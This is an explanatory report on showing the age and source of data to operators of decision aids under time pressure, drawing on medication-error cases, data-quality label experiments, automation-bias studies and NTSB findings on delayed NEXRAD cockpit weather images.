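# Showing the age and source of data to operators of AI decision aids under time pressure

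## What data age and provenance are, and what an operator does with them

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, alert, ranking or summary to act on. Examples include hospital software that lists a patient's drugs, a cockpit display of storms, and a program that ranks reports for an intelligence analyst. The operator is the person who uses the aid and makes or approves the decision. An overseer is an operator who approves, corrects or stops the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending messages largely on its own.

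All these systems work from data that a person or sensor collected earlier, often far away. The operator sees the system's conclusion but seldom sees how the data were collected. A designer can show some of that background on the screen, for instance by printing a time or the name of a source next to each item. It is not obvious that such labels change what people do under time pressure, though adding them seems like good practice. Time pressure here means having less time than a careful check of the available information would take.

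### Age, staleness and source

Suppose a clinic correctly lists a patient's drugs on 1 March. On 10 March her cardiologist stops one of them and records this in his own notes, but nobody updates the clinic's list. When an emergency doctor opens the list on 1 April, it is wrong because it still includes the stopped drug.

*Electronic Err* (Tang, 2004) discusses a real case of this kind. A 75-year-old woman came to an emergency department with chest pain and could not name all her drugs or give any of the doses. The admitting doctor printed the list from her clinic's electronic record and ordered what was on it. An hour later her heart rate had fallen below 40. Her cardiologist had recently decided to stop one heart-slowing drug and lower the dose of another because her heart was already beating too slowly. The list showed neither change, so she received the stopped drug and twice the intended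 dose of the other.

Data age is the time since someone or something observed the world. It is not the time since a file was saved or a screen refreshed. Engineers who study status updates have a formula for it, which *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of their field, sets out:

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Here t is the present moment and u(t) is the timestamp of the most recent update that has arrived. For the list above, the age on 1 April is 31 days. If a clerk opens the file on 30 March, fixes a spelling and saves it, the age calculated from the file's date would be two days, but the data age is still 31 days because nobody has rechecked the patient's drugs. The formula gives the correct age only if the timestamp records when the information was gathered. In Tang's case, the cardiologist's note repeated the old drug list next to his plan to change it, so a newer document contained older data.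 The age indicator on cockpit weather radar displays can mislead similarly, since it may count from when the picture was assembled rather than when the radar made its scan.

Data are stale when their subject has changed since the observation. Old data need not be stale. A blood group from ten years ago is almost certainly still right, while a heart rate from ten minutes ago may not be. A system that keeps accurate timestamps can always compute the age of its data, but it needs a new observation to determine whether they are stale. Re-verification is checking old data against a current observation before acting on them.

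When an operator can't check the data again, the next best thing is to know how fast that kind of data goes out of date. Anderson, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Errors and Gaps in Medication Discharge Planning for Hospitalized Older Adults*, followed 319 blood pressure and diabetes prescriptions that a hospital had changed before sending patients home, and 33% of them had changed again within 90 days. If changes arrive at a steady rate and independently of one another, about one in eight of these prescriptions is out of date after a month, and a list of five is entirely right only about half the time. Recently adjusted drugs probably change more than most, so an ordinary list should stay accurate for longer. Operators need to know the rate of change to judge from "31 days old" how likely a list is to be wrong.

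Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. According to *PROV-DM*, a standard model for such records from the web standards body W3C, their purpose is to help people judge the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of data. A medication list may record what a doctor prescribed, what a pharmacy handed over or what the patient says she takes, and these differ even when all are new. A week after discharge, 39% of the patients whom Anderson and colleagues surveyed reported taking, or not taking, at least one drug contrary to the hospital's summary. A note that the list came from the prescriber and that nobody had asked the patient might have revealed this discrepancy, which no date on the summary would have shown.

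Age and provenance (source) are kinds of meta-information, or information about information, as are reliability and uncertainty. Pfautz, Roth and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of Meta-Information in C2 Decision-Support Systems*, took up the term after interviewing experts in military command and control (C2), intelligence and firefighting. They argued that uncertainty alone was too narrow to cover what these experts reasoned about. What counts as meta-information depends on the task. A sensor's working condition is the information itself for a technician who maintains a field of sensors, but a commander choosing a target uses it to decide whether to trust a reported position. In one of the paper's examples, a commander learns that the enemy's reported location is 30 hours old and sends a scout to confirm it before moving.

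### From seeing a label to acting on it

A label changes a decision only if the operator sees it, understands it, gives it the right weight and can act on it.

This sequence condenses an older model from research on warnings. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, trace a warning from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and note that a failure at any stage can block the rest. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model to computer security and added the question of whether people are able to do what the message requires. She also cautions that people skip or repeat stages, so the sequence is more a checklist than a description of how people think.

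If nine in ten operators get past each step, about two-thirds get past all four. The step that stops the most operators limits how much a designer can gain by improving the others. If only half of operators notice the label, for example, even perfect wording cannot raise the share who act on it above half.

According to Cranor, people must look at a message, and keep looking long enough to take it in. A grey date at the foot of a printed medication list can fail on both counts. People also stop noticing what is always there, and other things nearby compete for their attention. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* lists other text on the same label, poor lighting and the involvement of other people among the outside influences on a warning. At this step, a designer can change the message's position, size or contrast, or clear other things away. A designer can also replace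 a passive message, which only appears on the screen, with an active one, which interrupts the task.

A doctor who reads "Updated 30 March" may think someone checked the drugs that day. Larger type would only lead more doctors to misread the date. The remedy is clearer wording, such as "Last checked with the patient on 1 March". Cranor adds that people can understand a message and still not know what to do about it, so a good warning includes the instruction, in this case to call the pharmacy.

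The doctor now knows that the list is 31 days old, but deciding how much weight to give that for this patient and this drug is harder. She can err by trusting a list that has probably changed or by discarding one that is probably fine. Pfautz and colleagues found three difficulties in commanders' use of meta-information, and two of them arise here. People combine the qualifiers of a single report badly, such as its reliability and its credibility, and they struggle to merge several reports that differ in age and source. The third difficulty is failing to notice the meta-information at all. An operator who has seen many false warnings discounts the next one, and one who fears delay more than error will find reasons to carry on. It helps to tell operators how quickly such data change and what has gone wrong before, and to leave the label off data whose age makes no difference.

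The last step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. The commander could send a scout because he had one and had time to wait. In Tang's case, a call to the patient's pharmacy confirmed the right drugs and doses, but only after the harm had occurred. An operator who has no fresher source, or no authority to delay, can understand the label and still act as he would have without it. Redesigning the label won't solve this problem. He needs a quick way to get a current observation, and then a sign on the screen that the new data have replaced the old. Time pressure can disrupt any step, but it affects this one most directly because checking takes time.

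### Two expectations about labels

The case for showing the age and source of data starts with the fact that people who didn't record the data know less about it. A doctor who wrote a list remembers how carefully she did it, but a stranger who opens it a month later does not. According to *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, a study of labels that grade the quality of data, users lose this knowledge as they move away from the data, and a tag could restore it. The operator also has facts that the system lacks. A patient may mention that she saw a cardiologist last week, which means far more to a doctor who can see that the list is a month old. In its strongest form, the expectation is that people who know the age and source of data will rely less on what is old and changes fast, but no less on what is fresh or changes slowly. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating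 AI in clinics, makes appropriate reliance the target, meaning that a clinician's confidence matches the system's real reliability, so a label that makes people a little more suspicious of everything misses that target.

The opposing expectation is that busy people will ignore one more item on the screen, with good reason. Reading a label takes a second or two, and most labels usually contain nothing that would change the decision. An operator who skips them saves a little time on nearly every case but loses heavily on a rare one that can't be recognized in time. Pfautz and colleagues noted in their slides that qualifiers "may be ignored under high time demands", and they warned that showing meta-information in all circumstances can overload people until they miss the part that matters. On this view, a label can even do harm by drawing attention away from something more useful. Labels also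 cost money to produce and maintain, and *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality* points out that this money is worth spending only if people use the labels and the labels affect what they decide.

The two expectations can both be right, for different people or different amounts of time. Testing them means comparing operators who have the label with operators who don't, to see whether the label makes them treat old and fresh data more differently, and whether that effect persists under time pressure. Asking people whether they like or remember the label does not answer either question.

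Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. The nursing article *Deciding with the machine* gives an example of the second error, in which a new nurse puts off reporting a patient's slow decline because "the system did not flag anything".

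Alert fatigue is the decline in response to warnings after many have proved unimportant. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient safety site, clinicians would be right to ignore most of the alerts they get, but they then ignore the critical ones as well. Alert fatigue is hard to measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews, and a high rate of dismissed alerts may simply mean that the alerts were poor.

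An operator with automation bias may never look at a label showing the data's age and source, because the recommendation beside it already seems finished. A designer can make the label more prominent, but prominent labels on every item reliably cause alert fatigue. It is also unclear how much time pressure adds to automation bias. *MDEF-AI* describes the bias as most pronounced when time is short, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that earlier findings disagree and that the effect may depend on the task.

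The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The objection fits the four steps, because awareness may help an operator give a label its proper weight but does not help if he cannot see the label or has no time to make a check.

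### Leaving old data to the system

Both expectations assume that the operator should deal with old data. Besides informing the operator, though, the system can correct the data by replacing or adjusting them to match current conditions, or block them by hiding old items or refusing an action that depends on them. Cranor recommends that designers consider these options first, because specialists treat warnings as a last resort for hazards that can't be designed away. For example, early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about each virus, but later ones quarantined the file without asking.

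The clinic in Tang's case considered two of these options. It asked its software vendor to update medication lists automatically, which would correct them, or failing that, to flag any list whose last change was older than the patient's last visit, which would inform the reader. While the clinic waited, nurses began to go through the drugs with each patient before the doctor's appointment, a form of re-verification that needed no new software. Both software changes have drawbacks. Many record systems already add a drug to the list when a doctor writes an electronic prescription, but stopping a drug, the change missed in this case, involves no prescription, so someone still has to edit the list by hand. The flag would have caught this case, but it would also appear after every visit at which nobody changed a drug, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

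Another drawback of correction is that it removes the operator's four steps, so the result depends entirely on the system having a current source and using it properly. When the correction is wrong, the operator sees a clean list that looks up to date, and has even less reason to doubt it than before.

A system can block an action with a soft stop or a hard stop. A soft stop is a warning that the operator can dismiss. It depends on the same four steps as any label, although the operator is more likely to see it. A hard stop prevents the action until a condition is met. For example, the AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The European Commission's text lets national or EU law waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where it would be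 disproportionate. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has made the case for hard stops in military targeting urgent. But hard stops also hold up sound decisions. If hospital software blocked access to any medication list more than a month old, a doctor treating an unconscious patient could not see the old list even when it was the best information available.

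## Estimating what an operator will read when time is short

Suppose a hospital system prints the age of a medication list beside it, and a hurried doctor orders from the list anyway. Time pressure may have kept her from looking at the date, led her to trust the list despite seeing the date, or led her to follow a quick rule that doesn't use the date, such as continuing every drug on the list.

People with little time use a label on the source of their data, at least when the label is simple and stays the same from one decision to the next. Extra detail helps them much less, and some labels slow people down without changing what they choose. Most of this evidence comes from labels that grade data quality in general. None of the label experiments described here tested showing the age of the data.

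### Labels that grade the quality of data

The most direct study of the question is *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality* (Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou, 2003), which examines how a decision maker's experience and available time affect the use of data quality labels.

The task came from earlier work by the same group. *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process* (Price and Shanks, 2011) describes its simple version, in which participants chose one of eight rental apartments. Each feature, such as the rent, had a "reliability" label, and commuting time was labelled much less reliable than the rest. One apartment was clearly the best for anyone who ignored the labels, but less attractive to anyone who took them into account. If a group with labels had the same favourite as a group without them, the researchers concluded that people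 had ignored the labels, which they called decision complacency.

Fisher and colleagues found that use of the labels rose with experience, from novices to professionals. They concluded that organisations should give the labels to managers with no experience in the relevant field, and should build them into data warehouses, the large pooled databases that managers consult for one-off questions. The finding and the advice are consistent if general working experience teaches people how to use a quality grade, while experience in a field gives them their own sense of which data to trust. If so, labels suit an experienced professional looking at unfamiliar data. An emergency doctor with a stranger's medication list is partly in that position, since she knows the drugs but not the clinic. But the abstract's conclusions are about experience, not time, so a designer whose operators have only seconds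 can take little reassurance from them.

Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999), in *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, had earlier compared no label, a two-level grade and a number on a scale. When the options differed clearly, labels changed which option the group preferred, and its members still agreed with one another. Price and Shanks report that in all the early experiments people used labels less when the task was complex or when they had little experience, and that the researchers attributed this to information overload. A deadline might well have the same effect, though this is an inference from task complexity to time pressure.

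Price and Shanks then tried to make the labels more useful. They interviewed nine decision makers and used the answers to design a traffic light for each feature, with an explanation of what the colours meant and where they came from. Sixty-two postgraduate students chose from 100 apartments at their own pace. The favourite apartment was the same with and without the lights. Of the 33 students who saw a red light on commuting time, only two ignored commuting time for that reason, although nearly all understood the light. Some thought the figure was probably not far wrong, several planned to check it when they visited, and one used it because "it was all that was available". These students understood the label but had nothing better to use, so complacency is a poor word for their behaviour.

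On a screen that ranked apartments by total score, the lights also increased the average decision time by 54%, from 4.14 to 6.38 (evidently minutes). When Price and Shanks had people think aloud, they found that the extra effort came early, before people had identified any candidates. Someone with a deadline could run out of time at that stage.

The groups were too small to show that the lights had no effect on choices. On the same screen, 12 of 15 students chose the favourite without the lights and 8 of 16 chose it with them, a large drop that could still be due to chance.

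It is unclear how far any of this applies to the age of data. Shanks (2001), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, explicitly excluded age and assumed that every record was up to date. A novice probably takes longer to use a date than a grade such as "poor", because the grade already includes a judgement about the data. The nine decision makers also considered labels giving the source or processing history of each feature, but found only accuracy generally useful. However, one of them would not trust any grade without knowing how it was derived, which is also a kind of provenance.

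### Looking at less

In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) tested the effect of cutting the time available to read a display. They trained 20 people to identify which of four states a simulated system was in from four displayed values. Half saw the values as numbers, and half saw a polygon whose shape changed with the values. Everyone had to reach 90% accuracy in training. The next day, the display stayed on screen for each person's average response time, half that time, or a quarter of it.

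| Display | Own pace | Full average time | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 98% | 90% | 88% | 58% |
| Polygon | 93% | 81% | 80% | 73% |

Even a time limit equal to people's own average hurt their performance, presumably because an average leaves too little time for the slower cases. Cutting the limit to half the average made almost no further difference, but halving it again lowered the number readers' performance by 30 percentage points. A designer who tests a screen only under moderate pressure could miss a drop like this.

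The polygon readers were faster in training, so their time limits were shorter, which allows a comparison in seconds. With about 1.8 seconds on screen, number readers got 88% right and polygon readers 81%. With about 0.9 seconds, number readers got 58% right and polygon readers 80%. The better display therefore depended on the time available, switching from polygons to numbers somewhere between those two times. The exact point is unknown because each group had only ten people.

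As the time limits tightened, missed answers increased more than wrong answers did. Coury and Boulette take a missed answer as a sign that the person had too little time to process the display, and a wrong answer as a sign of incomplete or inaccurate processing. A date or source printed beside the main data gives the operator more to read, and they may run out of time before they get to it.

Relevant information can also go unused at a slower pace. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and several universities had 24 of the laboratory's civilian staff hunt for targets on a gridded map. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, along with one, five or nine reports of its position. Each report had an even chance of being right and was otherwise one square off. People captured a target in 19.1 seconds on average with one report and about 21.1 seconds with five or nine, a difference that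 could easily be chance. A program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports contained useful information that people could not use in the time they had.

The same researchers then tested reliability labels on sources with 28 pairs of students. One partner read the reports and the other moved the units. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. In some rounds the screen showed these figures correctly, in others it showed nothing about reliability, and in others it swapped the two figures. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target with correct labels, 13.2 with none and 17.0 with swapped ones.

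The swapped labels could do this damage only if people read and believed them. This is the best evidence in the section that busy operators use information about a source. The benefit of the correct labels was less certain, because only the swapped labels differed significantly from the other two conditions. Pairs without labels may have worked out from their misses which source was better. The label was also about as simple as a label can be. It gave one figure for each of two sources, and the figures stayed the same through 18 targets. A pair could read it once and remember it, which is impossible with a date that differs on every item. Because the experiment kept the pace fixed, it does not show how much less people would use the label with half the time.

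Some pairs also saw everything on each other's screens. They were no faster, and they reported a poorer grasp of the situation and less trust in their partner.

### Leaning on the aid

A recommendation allows a hurried operator to skip much of the reading. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured this in pathology using the weight of advice, which compares a person's estimate before and after seeing what the AI recommends:

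W = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A pathologist who estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Across 28 participants, the average on a normalised version of this measure rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017), but it is modest, about half the standard deviation between participants. A move towards wrong advice raises the score as much as a move towards right advice.

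Some researchers treat it as settled that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier papers for this effect, the oldest from 1993, and uses it to check a new measure of reliance on AI. Forty people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. If the measure works, it should give the one-hour group higher scores. This is a reasonable check, but it assumes the effect of time pressure and so adds little independent support for it.

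Other results point the opposite way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, reviews an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In another experiment it reviews, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came before they had decided. When the recommendation appears may explain the conflict, because accepting it saves time for someone who hasn't yet decided, while reconsidering takes time for someone who has. If so, hurried operators are most likely to skip a label when the aid shows its recommendation first, and the age of the data should appear with the recommendation or before it.

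People who take more time do not always judge advice better. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) recorded how long people took over diagnoses with AI support. When the stakes were low, slower participants were more likely to keep to their own judgement when it was correct, with odds about three times as high for each unit on the study's time scale, but less likely to follow the AI when it was correct, with odds about 0.6 times as high. When the stakes were high, the link between slowness and correct self-reliance disappeared. The study did not control how long people took, so hard cases may have caused both the slowness and the doubt. Still, a label that only makes people hesitate may also make them hesitate over good advice.

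### Falling back on simpler rules

An operator can also read the label and then decide by a method that doesn't use it. *Ensuring Positive Impact of Data Quality Metadata* (Shankaranarayanan and Zhu, 2014) cites older decision research for the general pattern that people take shortcuts and accept a worse result when a task involves more data than they can handle.

One thorough way to choose an apartment is to score every feature of every option and add up the scores, so that a low rent can make up for a long commute. A simpler way, which psychologists call elimination by attributes, is to discard every option that fails on the most important feature, then do the same with the next feature. A quality label is awkward to use in the first method, because the reader has to decide how much less a doubtful feature should count. In the second, the reader can skip that feature.

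Shanks tested both methods on undergraduates, using 100 apartments and labelling each feature with an accuracy score from 0 to 100. The labels changed the outcome under elimination but not under adding, which suggests that they could affect choices under time pressure if it pushes people towards elimination. Only this experiment supports that idea, and a follow-up by Price and Shanks, with clearer labels and older students, found no change under either method.

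In Coury and Boulette's study, people working at their own pace spent longer on ambiguous cases than on clear ones, but under any of the time limits they spent the same time on both. This is worrying because a label on old data is meant to prompt the kind of second look that the time limits removed.

Telling people how to use a label can help. Shankaranarayanan and Zhu had 135 students rank digital cameras. Each feature was weighted by importance, and labels gave the accuracy of each weight as a percentage. Students who saw the labels also got a method for including them in the score. Their top choices differed from those of students without labels, regardless of their experience or the task's complexity. In the earlier experiments, novices had ignored such labels.

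On the complex task, which had seven cameras and eight features, labels reduced agreement among students with little work experience. The share who picked the group's most popular camera fell from 76% without labels to 52% with them. The change in top choices also shows only that people followed the method, not that they chose better cameras. *Enhancing decision-making with data quality metadata* (2021) is more positive about the benefits and interprets earlier research as showing that labels improve decisions. It agrees, however, that labels overload people, and it tests a visual display as a remedy.

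An operator who has only seconds needs a method much shorter than a scoring formula. The rule "If the medication list is over 30 days old, open the pharmacy record" requires one comparison. The rule's writer must know how fast medication lists change, but can work that out in advance.

### Drawing up a time budget

A designer can estimate whether a label has any chance of working by listing the seconds available for a decision and the seconds that each label takes. The time left over is

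S = T − B − r − w − c

where T is the time available, B is the time the decision takes without any label, r is the time to read the label, w is the time to work out what it means for this case, and c is the time to check the data. If S is negative, the operator cannot finish the check before the deadline, however good the label is.

Suppose a doctor has 60 seconds to order a patient's usual drugs and needs 45 of them to read the list and write the order, leaving 15 seconds to spare. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

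| Label and check | Read (r) | Work out (w) | Check (c) | Left over (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date for the list, with a rule; open pharmacy record | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| One date for the list, no rule; open pharmacy record | 2 | 5 | 10 | −2 |
| A date on each of five drugs, with a rule; open pharmacy record | 10 | 5 | 10 | −10 |
| Source of the list, with a rule; ask the patient | 3 | 1 | 20 | −9 |
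| One date for the list, with a rule; phone the pharmacy | 2 | 1 | 240 | −228 |

Only the first row fits in the doctor's 15 seconds. Separate dates for the five drugs would tell her more, but reading them and applying the rule takes all of that time and leaves none for checking anything. She has no time to ask the patient either, so a nurse would have to do it beforehand, as at the clinic in Tang's case. The phone call takes four minutes, so someone else has to make it or the order has to wait.

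Reading times should come from trained operators doing the real task, and the slow cases matter more than the average. People reading numbers in Coury and Boulette's study lost eight percentage points of accuracy when the time limit equalled their own average time. The study's design is a good model for a trial, which would measure how long people take at their own pace and then give them half and a quarter of that time. Novices and professionals may use labels differently, so each group needs its own figures.

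The time to work out what a label means is the easiest item to underestimate. Looking at a row of coloured lights takes seconds, but in Price and Shanks's experiment the lights added about two minutes to a decision. Measuring only how long people look at a label would miss most of that time. It is safer to time whole decisions with and without the label. This is essential for dates, because none of the experiments above gives a figure for them.

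A label that stays the same takes less time to read per decision than one that changes. If a label takes 3.6 seconds to read and stays the same for 18 decisions, as the source labels did in the Army experiment, an operator who remembers it spends an average of 0.2 seconds per decision reading it.

An operator who works through a queue also has to keep up over the whole shift. The average cost of a label per decision is then

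r + w + qc

where q is the share of decisions in which the label calls for a check. With the figures from the first row and a check in one case out of ten, that comes to 4 seconds. Over 200 decisions it adds up to more than 13 minutes, which the operator has to take from something else.

The designer could instead show the date only when the rule requires a check. The operator would then spend 13 seconds on one case in ten, or about 4 minutes over the same 200 decisions. This saving depends on every list having a known age. If a missing date could mean either "recent" or "unknown", the operator has to find out which, and that time must be added to the total.

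## Working out the true age and origin of the data

An operator can read a date in two seconds, apply the right rule and still go wrong if the date marks the wrong event. The best-documented case is cockpit weather radar, where the storm data are always older than the age in minutes shown on the screen.

### The age on a cockpit radar screen

Few small aircraft carry weather radar, so their pilots rely on a picture from NEXRAD, the US network of ground-based weather radars. The picture reaches them through a satellite subscription or a broadcast from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

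Each radar sweeps the sky at one angle after another, and a full set of sweeps takes several minutes. The radar sends its data to a service provider, which combines the latest data from every site into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to aircraft. The radars are not synchronized, so a new mosaic may contain no new data from some of them. *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age Differences and Impacts on Aviation*, by Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves, maps the age of the data in a mosaic from December 2017. The data ranged from three or four minutes old over central Louisiana to more than 13 minutes old around the point where Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas meet.

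The whole mosaic carries a single timestamp, the time the provider made it, and the age indicator in the cockpit counts from then. The FAA broadcasts its national mosaic every 15 minutes and its regional one every 2.5 minutes (FAA, 2024), and the displayed age includes the pilot's wait for the next broadcast. It leaves out the time taken by the radar sweep, the transfer to the provider and the wait for the provider to make the next mosaic.

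The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, warned pilots about this gap in *Actual Age of NEXRAD Data Can Differ Significantly From Age Indicated on Display*, a safety alert issued on 19 June 2012 and revised in 2015. In the worst case, the oldest weather in the image could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the indicator showed, though the NTSB did not think such extremes were typical. This difference is added to the displayed age, so an image that updates every five minutes could show weather 25 minutes old, according to Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous*.

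A storm moving at 30 knots (nautical miles per hour) travels half a nautical mile in one minute and 7.5 in 15 minutes. A pilot who sees "1 min" beside the picture and allows half a nautical mile for the storm's movement could be wrong by seven nautical miles if the data is 15 minutes old.

### The two accidents in the alert

On the evening of 19 December 2011, a pilot with four passengers was flying a single-engine Piper to Waco, Texas, and steering around a line of storms. He had a portable Garmin unit that could show the satellite mosaic, and was talking to a controller. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* reproduces their exchange. At 21:33 the controller told him about a "heavy to extreme" storm cell eight miles ahead and to the right, and he held his heading to pass south of it. At 21:42 the controller saw him heading into heavy weather and suggested a turn. The pilot replied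 that he was in bad weather and would try to get out. Two minutes later the plane disappeared from radar. Its left wing had broken off, and all five people aboard died near Bryan.

An NTSB meteorologist matched the satellite images to the original radar sweeps. The mosaic stamped 21:45 showed a sweep that had begun 7 minutes 18 seconds earlier, and the provider took another 1 minute 4 seconds to create the image for display. The weather in it was then 8 minutes 22 seconds old, but the age indicator would probably have shown one minute. That image came too late to matter. According to the alert, the last three images the pilot probably received were about six, seven and almost eight minutes old, and each was marked as one minute old. His screen would still have shown him flying along the edge of the rain, clear of it.

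The storms were moving at 45 knots, so they covered 6.3 nautical miles in 8 minutes 22 seconds, compared with 0.75 nautical miles in one minute. A new patch of rain also began to form southwest of the crash site at about 21:36 and grew rapidly over the next nine minutes. A pilot who knows the age of the picture can estimate where the storms in it have moved, but he can't do that for a storm that formed after the picture was made.

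The NTSB listed the pilot's reliance on outdated radar information as a contributing cause. But according to the same report's summary, the weather on his screen was only "a couple of minutes" behind, which contradicts the meteorologist's figure.

The other accident is weaker evidence about the indicator. On 25 March 2010, a helicopter ambulance pilot who had dropped off a patient in Jackson, Tennessee, wanted to get back to his base in Brownsville before a storm arrived. About halfway through the flight, his display received one mosaic, marked about one minute old, but the weather in it was about five minutes old. It showed the storm seven miles from the base when the storm was already crossing the base. The helicopter crashed 2.5 miles short of the base, killing the pilot and two nurses.

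But he had taken off before that image arrived, so its age can't explain why he set off, though a correct age might have persuaded him to turn back halfway. Kenny, writing for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), notes that the pilot relied on a colleague's description of the radar by telephone. The call included an estimate that the storm was moving at 22 knots, but it later reached 61. The official cause, reprinted in Plane crash map's *N855HW accident description*, is the pilot's decision to fly into approaching bad weather. It doesn't mention the display.

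### Whether pilots already knew

Many pilots thought the alert was old news. A columnist for the online flying magazine Air Facts called it an insult to people who teach pilots. He quoted his April 2003 article, in which he had written that nobody could relate the displayed age to the time of the radar sweep, and that the true age might be 10 to 20 minutes. Trescott, in *NTSB Alert*, also called the problem old news, but added that pilots seem to believe anything they read on a GPS or computer. The owner's manual for the Garmin unit in the Bryan crash described the radar data as "not real-time" and suitable only for long-range planning.

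The information was in print, as the critics said. The NTSB had complained only that published guidance discussed delays in general without saying how large the gap between the indicator and the weather could be, and the 2003 article did give that gap. But many pilots had not learned this. Investigators asked the surviving pilots at the Brownsville company how far the cockpit picture lagged behind real time. According to Kenny, their answers ranged from 30–60 seconds to 5–6 minutes, even though the company seemed to have an outstanding training programme. One pilot who commented on the Air Facts column knew about the delay, but admitted that he had "been looking at the displayed age" and ought to multiply it by four or five.

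A few interviews and a reader's comment are weak evidence, but they suggest why publishing the information was not enough. Pilots remembered vaguely that the picture was old, while the screen showed them an exact number.

The number is still the time since the provider compiled the image, according to Garmin's *Weather Product Age*. The FAA's *Use of Flight Deck Displays of Digital Weather and Aeronautical Information* (2024) tells pilots to correct it themselves by assuming that the weather is at least 7 to 8 minutes older than the time stamp, and to use the picture only for staying well away from storms. But 7 to 8 minutes is not a true minimum, since the gap was about four minutes at Brownsville, and it is much too small a safety margin for the 20-minute worst case. Pilots also have to remember the correction and add it while flying near a storm, so it would be safer for the display to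 add it.

Accidents of this kind continued after the alert. The NTSB listed the pilot's reliance on weather technology with known delays as a contributing cause of a fatal crash in 2015. But the shower developed near the crash site at the time of the crash, so even an accurately dated picture would probably not have shown it. The NTSB (2023) described the same delays in its report on another aircraft that broke up in flight.

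### Observation, processing and display

The radar case involves three different times. Observation time is when a person or sensor observed the world. Processing time is when someone, or some software, turned the observations into a product such as a mosaic, a signed note or a summary. Display time is when the operator sees it. The data age is the sum of the two intervals between them:

data age = (processing − observation) + (display − processing)

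Bass and colleagues call the second part product latency and think users generally understand it and allow for it. Users tend to overlook the first part, and a display that counts from the processing time leaves it out.

| Data | Observation to processing | Processing to display | Data age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar mosaic stamped 21:45, Bryan | 7 min 18 s | 1 min 4 s | 8 min 22 s |
| Hospital note | 6 h 45 min | 15 min | 7 h |
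| Clinic's drug list | 29 days | 2 days | 31 days |

The note in the table follows an example in *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on AI that reads intensive care notes. Doctors often write up their notes late in the day, so the text a program reads at 16:00 may describe an assessment from 09:00. The signing time of 15:45 is invented. The drug list comes from the opening example, including the clerk's spelling correction on 30 March.

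Designers sometimes show when a product was made instead of when its data were observed, because the production time is always available to the last system in the chain. That system has the observation time only if every earlier system passed it on. Experiments have compared formats for printing a time on radar images, but a better format won't help if the number shown is based on the wrong event.

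### Dating a conclusion with several inputs

A decision aid often combines data of different ages. Its conclusion should carry the date of the oldest input that it depends on. Suppose a program recommends a dose using a weight from this morning, a kidney test from yesterday and a drug list from 31 days ago. The program may have run one second ago, but the recommendation is 31 days old. For inputs with ages a₁ to aₙ,

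age of conclusion = max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

This rule never makes a conclusion look newer than its evidence, but applied carelessly it makes conclusions look too old. The mosaic that Bass and colleagues mapped contained data more than 13 minutes old, but a pilot over central Louisiana depended on data three or four minutes old. A "13 min" stamp on the whole image would have been wrong for that pilot, and pilots who kept finding it wrong would have stopped believing it. A designer should show the age of the part of the image in use. For a recommendation, the designer can check whether each input could have changed in a way that would alter the result. A date of birth doesn't change, so taking it from a ten-year-old form should not make today's dose recommendation look ten years old.

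### Copies that reset the date

Copying makes old data look new because the copy takes the date of the document it is pasted into. Hospital doctors copy notes every day. Many have to write a new note on each patient, and pasting in yesterday's is the quickest way to start because most of it still applies.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one US health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author, so copying can hide who wrote the text as well as when.

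Repeated text is not always stale or copied. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that a typical outpatient note in 2018 repeated 58.8% of its text, up from 47.9% in 2009. Doctors had copied only 14.7% of the text in 2018, while templates had supplied 55.9%. A template can insert the latest laboratory result each time someone opens a new note.

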